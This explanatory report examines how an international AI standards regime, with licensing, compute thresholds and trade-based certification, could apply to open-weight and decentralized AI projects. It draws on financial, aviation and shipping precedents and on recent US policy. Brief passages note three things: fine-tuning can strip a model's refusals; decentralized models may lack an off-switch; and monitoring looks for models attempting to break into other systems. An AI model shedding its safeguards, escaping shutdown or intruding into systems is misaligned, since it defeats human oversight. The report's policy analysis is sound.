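# How an international AI standards regime could reach open-source and decentralized AI projects

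## What are AI standards, open-weight models and decentralized AI projects?

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are agreed requirements for how people build, test, secure and manage AI systems. A growing number of them concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their drafters usually assume that the developer is a company that trains a model, keeps it on servers it controls, sells access to it and can admit auditors. Many AI projects work differently. Some publish the finished model for anyone to download. Others train a model on computers that people contribute over the internet, and a few of these aim to have no operator eventually. No binding international regime for frontier AI exists. If states agreed on one, it would have to deal with both kinds of project, and some of the usual tools of product regulation would not work on them.

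### Standards, laws, certificates and audits

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document that a recognized body approves by consensus and that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* uses this narrow definition but notes that other scholars also count rules from business consortia and open-source communities. The wider definition suits frontier AI better because industry groups and government AI safety institutes write much of the guidance in that field. Under this definition, a standard is any agreed technical or procedural requirement, and it is voluntary unless a law, a contract or market pressure makes it binding.

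A regulation is binding from the start because a state enacts it and can punish whoever breaks it. Some standards spread without enforcement. Railways, for example, adopt a common gauge so that trains can pass from one network to the next. Safety standards offer no comparable incentive, and Roberts and Ziosi argue that they typically need pressure from regulators, customers or reputational concerns to spread. The 50 standards experts they interviewed reported low take-up of international AI standards, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organization manages its AI.

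Certification is one way to show compliance with a standard. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO leaves certification to separate certification bodies, which accreditation bodies, in ISO's terms, formally recognize. In an audit, outsiders inspect records, systems and working practices and report what they find, whether or not a certificate follows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word for third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. The audits it describes include deep access to information, which someone must be able to grant.

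Governments can give a voluntary standard legal force by citing it in legislation, which makes following it a duty. The European Union takes a less direct route under its AI Act, the general law on AI that it adopted in 2024. The Act states requirements in broad terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn them into technical specifications, reviews the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed ("harmonized") standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that public authorities must prove that its product does not comply, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company may still satisfy the law by its own methods, but it has to make its own case and risks the regulator disagreeing. Most companies with a product to sell will therefore prefer the standard, which makes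 it nearly mandatory in practice.

The first AI standard to get this status was EN 18286, which covers quality management systems. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that companies using the standard gain the presumption for Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it serves providers of high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or law enforcement, which are defined by their use and not by the power of the model inside. The legal duties it helps providers meet do not apply yet. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that EU legislators moved the earliest of them to December 2027, partly because the standards were late.

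General-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, have no harmonized standard yet. In the meantime, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and those who follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" for the Commission to assess. A code does not carry the presumption of conformity, but Article 40, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, extends that presumption to general-purpose models as soon as a listed standard covers them. If the standards bodies refuse the job or miss the deadline, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect. Under the European Commission's *Article 41* text, a developer who does not follow those specifications must justify an equivalent solution.

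An international standard does not necessarily meet the requirements of a law on the same subject. According to the European Commission, the EU needed a separate quality management standard for the AI Act because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management that the Act requires.

### Degrees of openness

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. A comparatively small program, the deployment code, uses the file to produce answers. Developers differ in whether they release the weights, the deployment code, and the code and data used for training.

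In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of large advanced economies, published a non-binding typology with four degrees of openness. The first row of the table adds closed models to the typology.

| Type of release | What the developer provides | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access only (closed) | Answers, through an app or a programming interface, often for a fee | Ask questions and build products on the service, for as long as the developer allows it |
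| Weights available | Weights and deployment code, under a license that restricts use | Download, run and alter the model in private, lawfully only within the license |
| Open weights | The same files, under an open-source license | Do all this for any purpose and redistribute altered copies |
| Open source | Training code as well, with the training data or, where sharing is impossible, a detailed account of it | Study how the developer made the model and attempt something similar |
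| Open source with open data | Training code and all the training data | Inspect the data and repeat the training, given enough computing power |

People commonly use "open-weight" for the second and third rows together. That makes sense for enforcement, because in both cases strangers have the same kind of file on their own disks and only the license differs. Licenses can set strict terms. Meta's Llama license, for instance, restricts commercial use above certain user numbers and forbids using Llama to train competing models. But Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, said in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a file of weights is basically data and contains no copyrightable work. If courts agree, a developer whose license rests on copyright will have little to enforce.

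Full openness is rare among competitive models. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, sorted 68 models and found 28 closed, 20 with weights available, 20 with open weights and none that met either definition of open source. Fully open models exist, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Pythia from the group EleutherAI, but RedMonk left them out as not particularly competitive. So for frontier AI, the decision that matters is whether to publish the weights. Anyone who has them can change how the model behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can also remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

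### Distributed and decentralized training

Openness concerns what a developer does with a model once it exists, which is separate from who trained it and where. Writers on AI policy often confuse two ways of training a model across multiple locations. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose distinguishing them in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates the work across several physically distant pools of computers. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, using more than one data center. Developers do this mainly because it is hard to find enough electricity for everything at a single site. In decentralized training, a community of contributors provides the computers, and no central entity coordinates them.

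By 2025 the startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had each trained models of around 10 billion parameters on processors on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Kryś and colleagues classify Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 as decentralized, though they acknowledge that no training system was yet fully decentralized. The term therefore covers a range. At one end, many parties lend computers to a project that a known company organizes. At the other, which was still a goal when they wrote, the network is permissionless, meaning anyone may join without approval. Participants in such a network would check one another's work cryptographically, and training would continue if any one of them dropped out.

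Most open projects are not decentralized. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek publish weights that they trained themselves, and AI2, a single institute, releases everything about OLMo. GPT-4.5 is a closed model whose training was distributed. Most decentralized projects intend to publish what they make, since their stated purpose is to give people collectively owned alternatives to the big companies' products, but a project can be decentralized without publishing anything.

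### From chips to users

All these projects depend on a chain of suppliers, starting with specialized processors that firms such as Nvidia design and a few factories make. Cloud companies and the largest AI developers install thousands of these processors in data centers. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use. The developer rents or owns the computing capacity, gathers data and trains the model.

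How a model reaches its users depends on how the developer releases it. A closed developer runs the model itself, or has a cloud partner do so, and customers send their requests over the internet. An open-weight developer uploads the model file to a model host, a site such as Hugging Face, where others can download it. Some of them produce derived models by fine-tuning the original, merging it with another, compressing it to run on cheaper machines, or training a smaller model on its answers (distillation). Software companies then build the original or a derived model into an application, such as a customer-service assistant or a tool for screening job applicants, whose users may not know which model it contains.

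Flaws pass down this chain. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of bias, which a model absorbs from its training data and passes on to the systems that others build on it. Information about a model passes down less readily, so Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it documentation of its capabilities and limitations, with an exemption for some open-source releases. Model hosts, cloud companies and chip suppliers can act as gatekeepers, meaning they could refuse a service that a project needs.

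### Training compute

Laws on frontier AI need some way to pick out the models they cover, and legislators have often used training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models a simple approximation works well:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model processes the token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter.

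Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is somewhat below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that the AI Act set in 2024, but training the same model on twice as much text would exceed it. A model with 10 billion parameters, the size of those early decentralized runs, would need 6 × 10²² FLOP to train on one trillion tokens, about a hundredth as much as the larger model.

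This figure appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. It also spares small developers, who cannot afford runs of that size. It is less reliable as a measure of danger. Compute thresholds rest on the assumption, as Kryś and colleagues put it, that compute is a rough proxy for capability and so steers attention towards the riskiest models. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, and distillation can pass on some of a large model's skill for a small fraction of the original compute. The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models is only some of them, and training after the main run has to be added separately.

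### What frontier standards assume

Rules for the most capable models are written for an identifiable developer who controls the weights, can monitor the model's use and can withdraw it if something goes wrong. The AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its term for the most capable class. In the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, these developers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and must track and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures, all of which a closed developer can do.

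A developer that publishes a model's weights can still be identified. Meta is known to have made Llama, for example, so a regulator can write to Meta. Decentralized projects have so far also had a company or a named group behind them, so in practice a regulator can mostly identify a developer for them too. In a fully permissionless network, a regulator would find only participants, each responsible for a small part of the work.

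An open-weight developer loses control of the weights on the day of release. Until then, the developer can test the model, delay its release or decide not to release it, so a standard that applies before release can still work. A decentralized project may never have such a period, because contributors usually train separate copies of the model and periodically combine their changes, which gives many people working copies before training ends.

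Monitoring fails in much the same way for both kinds of project. A company that runs its own model can keep logs and notice a customer who keeps asking about pathogens. When the model runs on someone's private machine, the publisher receives no logs and has to learn of misuse from researchers, the press or the victims. Cloud companies that run open models for paying customers could see some of this misuse.

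Withdrawal is the hardest to replace, because copies of a model, including altered ones, remain after the publisher deletes the official download page. Kryś and colleagues argue that this is still not a large-scale spread of capability, because running a powerful model for many users takes specialized hardware that is mostly in big data centers, where authorities can intervene. Decentralized projects are trying to remove that dependence by running models, as well as training them, across participants' own machines. If they succeed, no single supplier could switch such a model off. The same paper reports that people in the decentralized AI community recognized this "no off-switch" problem but had no clear solution to it in 2025.

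## How would an international regime pass obligations down from states to projects?

An international agreement binds the states that join it, but companies and volunteers build most AI. For the agreement's standards to reach them, each state has to write the standards into its own law and enforce that law, and the companies it regulates may have to impose conditions on their own customers and suppliers. This creates a compliance hierarchy, a chain in which each level must meet a standard and make the level below it do the same. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most detailed version, but no group of states has built it.

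### From the international body down to the data center

States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify the states that meet them. The authors call this jurisdictional certification because it certifies a state's system of regulation, not its individual companies. To be certified, a state would have to put the standards into law and show that it can enforce them. Companies would deal with their own national regulator. The authors prefer this to international inspection of companies because inspectors who examined a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety might also learn how to copy its work. A small state that could not afford an expert regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for it, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

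Each certified state would issue three kinds of license. A model license would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The suggested threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training, the developer would tell the regulator which data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and either the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. A company license would cover developers who train on a large scale. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they follow guidance on sharing models. A data-center license would cover sites with more than about 1,000 specialized chips.

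The data-center license extends the standard furthest down the chain. Its holder could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company or for an unlicensed project. The holder would also have to account for the chips it bought and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes. These reports would help regulators notice a developer who splits one training run among several providers to stay under the threshold. The rules would therefore still affect a developer that had never contacted a regulator, once it tried to rent enough chips. They would not reach volunteers who pool their own computers, because those volunteers rent nothing. The early decentralized runs were too small to need a license anyway.

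Open-weight developers would have more trouble with the model license. Trager and his co-authors want regulators to control access to a licensed model, including by requiring protection against forbidden kinds of fine-tuning and unauthorized copying of the weights. Nobody can provide that protection once the weights are public. A strict reading of the condition rules out any open-weight model above the threshold, though on a looser reading the guidance on sharing models could permit some releases after testing.

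Trade would give other states a reason to join. A certified state would allow the import or sale of an AI product only if every state in the product's supply chain was certified. It would also refuse to export specialized chips, and possibly models, to uncertified states. A certificate would not guarantee access to chips, since exporting states already apply their own conditions. The proposal also borrows a "no undercut" policy from the export-control groups for missile and chemical technology, meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from going to another.

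### Enforcement as a condition of the certificate

International agreements often fail when someone has to punish a violator. Cutting off trade is costly for the state that does it, while the benefit goes to everyone, so each state prefers to leave the job to others. Trager and his co-authors would ease this free-rider problem by making the trade restrictions one of the standards. Trager, Kreps and Harack's short summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, lists a ban on importing goods that contain uncertified AI as a condition of certification, and a ban on exporting chips as a possible further condition. A state that kept buying from an uncertified neighbor would fail its own review and lose its certificate, and the other members would then have to stop trading AI goods with it too. States could spare a violator only by agreeing to change the rules,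 which takes the kind of joint effort that punishment normally takes.

The mechanism works only while the certified states together form a market that states want to stay in. Suppose that one large country leaves, and that a smaller member does half of its AI trade with that country and 30 percent with the remaining members. The smaller member would lose half of its trade by staying but only 30 percent by leaving, so it will probably leave, which would make membership worth less to the next state. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a key market could set off such a cascade. The agreement might then weaken until members merely ask one another to enforce the standards, or it might collapse. If the departing country were home to popular open-weight models, companies in the remaining member states that had built on those models would have to replace them, and some would surely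 lobby their own governments to leave too.

### The record in finance, aviation and shipping

The design draws on three existing systems, of which the one in finance comes closest to making enforcement part of the standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It reviews whether a country has the laws that its 40 Recommendations call for and, separately, rates whether those laws work, using 11 outcomes. Countries that have promised to fix strategic gaps go on the "grey list", and the worst cases go on the "black list". FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) calls for extra checks on dealings with all black-listed countries and for countermeasures against the most serious cases. *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (National Law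 Review, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, countermeasures applied to Iran and North Korea. Myanmar, the only other country on the black list, had until February 2027 to show progress before FATF considered countermeasures against it.

Under Recommendation 19, FATF expects countries to make their banks carry out the extra checks when it calls for them, and to be able to impose countermeasures at its request. The legal force still comes from national law. As National Law Review points out, American banks' duties come from US statutes, regulations and sanctions, and grey-listing does not by itself oblige them to investigate every customer with a link to the listed country.

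Even so, the list puts pressure on governments. FATF grey-listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024 over weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit transactions. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the government agreed to an action plan, supervised banks more closely, opened up information on who owns companies and prosecuted more cases. FATF judged the plan substantially complete in June 2026, checked the reforms on site and removed the country from the list on 30 October. Foreign banks could still deal with Côte d'Ivoire while it was listed, but many of their transactions were liable to more scrutiny, delay and cost.

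FATF has been much more successful at getting countries to pass laws than at making those laws effective. Trager and his co-authors cite a rise in compliance with its recommendations from 36 percent of countries in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but according to FATF's own summary, the 76 percent refers to laws and regulations. In the same review, 52 percent of countries had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent met the requirements for effectiveness in that area, as reported in Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 percent of the outcomes it had assessed in the least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. An AI certificate based only on a country's statutes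 would be easy to earn and would show little about whether those statutes worked.

In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how each state supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic services, and publishes the results. ICAO leaves it to national authorities to ground airlines, since it has no power to do so itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and can bar the airlines of a country that fails from operating in the United States. Because the FAA assesses the regulator, a careful airline can suffer for its government's failings. China recognizes foreign crew licenses only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. States that fall short can also get help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia,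 Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the decline. Trager and his co-authors give most of the direct credit to the wider network of national regulators, airlines and airports.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), also a UN agency, audits states in a similar way and has no enforcement powers either. Instead, ports can turn away or detain ships from a state that falls short on key standards. A ship from a compliant state also risks costly inspections and delays if it has called at a port in a non-compliant one. This second penalty is the nearest precedent for a supply-chain rule on AI, because it applies to a ship for its past contact with a non-compliant state.

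| Step | Finance | Aviation | Shipping | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | 40 Recommendations | ICAO standards | IMO standards | Voluntary standards, but no agreed minimum for states |
| Review of states | Laws and results | Safety oversight | Compliance with IMO rules | None yet; the IAIO's proposed job |
| Gatekeeper | Banks | Aviation authorities | Ports | Data centers, chip exporters, product regulators |
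| What the gatekeeper can stop | Payments | Flights | Entry to port | Chip shipments, large rentals of compute and product sales, but not the copying of a file |

States could agree to supply the missing review, but no agreement would create a checkpoint for model files equivalent to an airport. FATF also presumes that a country is acceptable until FATF lists it, and its black list has three countries. Under the IAIO, every state would start without a certificate, so the first members would have to restrict AI trade with most of the world or give other states time to join.

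### A medical-software company

Suppose a company in a certified state sells hospitals a program that summarizes patients' records. The company built the program by fine-tuning an open-weight model that it downloaded for free. The model's developer works in a state without a certificate and trained it with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have required a license in a certified state.

The company has to know where the developer trained the model. This is easy if it downloaded the original from the developer's own page. If it downloaded a derived model, the page may name only the last person who altered it, and the file has no reliable mark of origin. The hospital would probably ask for a written assurance and rely on it. The national regulator has to check that the assurance is true, while the IAIO checks only whether the regulator does this properly. For goods whose origin is hard to see, Trager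 and his co-authors point to chain-of-custody auditing, as used to certify sustainable timber, where auditors trace wood from the forest through a series of certified traders. Someone who merges two models from a public website and uploads the result may not have the invoices and suppliers that timber merchants have.

The ban's effect depends on its wording. If it covers "import or sale", as in the full proposal, the company cannot sell its program at home or in any other certified state until it replaces the model. The shorter summary mentions only the import of goods. Under that wording, the company might still be able to sell its program at home, because it imported only a free file, but a foreign competitor could not import an identical program. Under either wording, people could still download the model and run it privately. For example, a hospital technician could install the original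 model on the hospital's own machine.

The developer loses little from an import ban because it earned nothing from the download. It loses some popularity and perhaps future customers for its paid services. An import ban therefore puts strong pressure on states whose companies sell AI abroad, but much less on states whose developers give it away. Withholding chips would hurt such a developer more, since it would need them for its next model.

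### Trade law and downloads

An appendix to the proposal argues that such a ban would probably be legal, assuming that the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) apply to AI at all, which lawyers dispute. Those rules let states restrict trade to protect life, health or safety if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protecting their own industry. A separate exception covers measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security interests. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also favors rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could provide, although standards set by a small group of states would presumably count for less.

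Many disputes would depend on the WTO's "necessity test". Judges weigh the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure helps protect it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect import and export controls to pass as long as they effectively reduce the risks from AI.

That condition is hard to meet for open-weight models. A government that bans the hospital program while anyone can download the model inside it would struggle to show that the ban contributes much to safety. The exporting state could also suggest that the importing state test the public weights itself, a milder measure than banning the model because of its origin. The importer might answer that tests cannot reveal everything about how a model was trained, and that the ban gives other governments a reason to regulate. But pressure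 on a foreign government is harder to defend as a health measure. Another weakness is that the exceptions usually apply to a final product and, according to the appendix, only "arguably" extend to how it was made. A rule about where a model was trained concerns how it was made.

Customs officers can hold a hospital scanner at the border until the importer declares which model runs inside it, but a download doesn't pass through customs. Trager and his co-authors accept that software is harder to control than physical products and say that export controls would have to evolve. Until they do, a government would have to apply its import rule later, such as at product approval, in public purchasing or in an app store. Medical software often needs a regulator's approval before a hospital may use it, so the regulator could also ask where the model came from. Applied this way, the import rule becomes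 an ordinary product rule, which a state can enforce without any international certificate.

### Enforcement where people use the model

In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish the few states where companies develop the leading models, chiefly the United States and China, from "deployer states", where businesses adapt and use those models. A deployer state has little power over a developer abroad, but it can fine businesses in its own territory without help from any foreign government.

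The authors expect this to work better than regulating big technology platforms has. Adapting a model costs far less than developing one, so they expect many small and medium-sized companies to do it. Such companies cannot easily outbid a regulator for expert staff, and they do not form a small group with a common interest in lax enforcement. Companies that follow the rules will want their competitors to follow them too, and the state can let them sue. All this depends on a market with many deployers, so the authors want governments to prevent market concentration first.

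The approach suits open-weight and decentralized models fairly well. The medical company's home state can require it to test its program, document it and correct its faults, no matter where the model was trained. The state can do this even if the model's developer never responds or the network that trained the model has dissolved.

Product approval does little about private misuse, because a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home offers no product and will never apply for approval. Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers cannot deal with every risk of a general-purpose model. They also want deployer states to influence developers by forming coalitions in the international standards bodies, where each national body usually has one vote. They give the EU's AI Act as an example, since American and Chinese companies that want European customers have a reason to meet European standards.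 That reason is weaker for a developer who publishes a model for free and sells nothing in Europe.

### The case against a central institution

Another objection is that any central body would come too early. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, call efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature and ill-suited". They argue that models change quickly, sometimes because other people train them further after release, and that no single body has the expertise to keep up. Rivalry between the United States and China also leaves little that a worldwide organization could agree on. They favor a network of overlapping groups, including national AI safety institutes, standards bodies and forums such as the G7, in which one group can fail without stopping the others. They base this approach on the internet, which has no central governing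 body. They admit that the internet's history is also a warning, because it spread harmful information widely and engineers had to add security afterwards.

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, go further and would rely heavily on voluntary private standards. They call this a "second-best" solution that should be compared with actual government regulation, not an ideal version of it. Private standard-setting can at least be open to volunteers, as it is at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core technical rules. It has no formal membership, and anyone may join its mailing lists and meetings. Contributors to a decentralized AI project could help write a standard in such a forum, which they would have little chance to do in an organization of states. But a project would face no penalty for ignoring the standard, and the low take-up of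 AI standards that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported suggests that many projects would ignore it.

Kerry and colleagues are right that a worldwide body would be hard to agree on now. Trager and his co-authors acknowledge that powerful states' interests diverge more over AI than they did over aviation or atomic power, and they suggest that a few states could start. FATF began that way, when the G7 created it. A small certifying club could be one of the groups in Kerry and colleagues' network. The two sides mainly disagree about whether it is worse to commit to the wrong rules too soon or to let states attract developers by weakening their rules. A loose network does little to stop states from weakening their rules, because a state that ignores the network keeps its access to everyone's markets.

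### A stricter treaty based on chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping the most advanced AI development altogether. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty puts the United States and China in charge, each with a veto, and relies more on controlling hardware than on access to markets.

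| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban begins at the level where Trager and his co-authors would start to require a license. To enforce it, states would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared and monitored facility. They would register the location, type and number of the chips and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and two weeks' notice. Countries outside the treaty normally could not buy chips. If sanctions failed to stop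 a dangerous project, members could take stronger action to disrupt it.

The figure of 16 is based on how quickly that many H100s can compute. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Sixteen running at half of full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second, so they need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Small unregistered clusters could therefore do hobby projects but would be too slow for prohibited ones.

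Volunteers could not get around the limit by keeping their chips in separate homes either. The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, if very fast connections link them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". A decentralized project with more combined power than 16 H100s would have to move its chips into a declared facility, and so would no longer be decentralized. Such a project may be hard to find. The authors think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. Enforcement against small groups would depend on sales records, police work and informers.

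Compute limits also weaken over time. The authors estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years, an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which would affect people who publish ideas and code but never train a large model. They call this unfortunate but necessary, and admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

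Even this treaty could not recall models whose weights are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them with open weights. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using the open models, and they aim only to prevent large modifications. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the amount at which the treaty's monitoring begins. That much fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

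## How much of such a regime exists, and would rival states share one?

Governments and companies have so far produced voluntary commitments, several rounds of talks and one new intergovernmental organization, but no binding regime. Most of these efforts leave out the people who publish open-weight models, and none yet binds the United States and China to the same rules.

### The White House Accord

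On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

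The White House set dates on 3 December, after meeting with the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

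A company that misses these dates will face no penalty. The Accord creates no legal requirement, puts no agency in charge of supervision and sets up no government certification, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could each pass an audit against different standards. The signatories promised to meet regularly to write shared standards. The text leaves room for later legislation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

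Some signatories, including Google with Gemma and OpenAI with gpt-oss, publish open-weight models as well as closed ones. If one of them released a frontier model's weights, it could apply all four layers up to the day of release, but could not monitor the copies afterwards. A volunteer project has no board and usually no money for an auditor. Nvidia also signed, but the four layers cover only a company's own models, not those its customers train on its chips. The Accord therefore lacks the lower levels that a compliance hierarchy needs.

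### The August decision on testing

Under an executive order of June 2026, a separate American program lets developers give the government access to a model for testing for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials described the details to companies privately on 4 August. Bloomberg then reported that the program would not test Chinese open-weight models (*China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, The Straits Times).

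Other accounts of the meeting support that report but describe a wider exemption. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites several people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, so American open models are exempt too. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) mentions the American models in its headline. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not announce the decision publicly.

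The program would have had little influence on Chinese developers in any case. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that American companies take part to stay on good terms with the government, and that "China doesn't care about that." A decentralized project could not meet the conditions of a review either. While officials examine a model, the company has to restrict its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who opens it, which is impossible when contributors each keep a working copy at home.

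The exemption may not last. At the same meeting, officials told companies that they were considering an extension to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing one. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it happened, because the framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and the capability threshold is classified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. A small project could therefore come under the framework without having seen the rule or the threshold.

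The government can still test an open model that is exempt from the program, because officials can download it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models this way. But the center, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

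### Talks between governments

The American government has openly opposed a worldwide regime. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, its delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance" in favor of national control over AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, whereas the first such summit, in 2023, concentrated on safety. MeriTalk observes that the new language fits the Trump administration's positions.

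Washington has nevertheless kept talking to Beijing. After a 2026 summit in Beijing, both sides signaled interest in AI "guardrails", and American media reported that the agenda had included the misuse of open-source tools by groups outside government. On 26 September the two countries announced an AI dialogue, which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets as a pragmatic effort. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said the two sides agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Neither statement creates a duty for anyone who trains or publishes a model.

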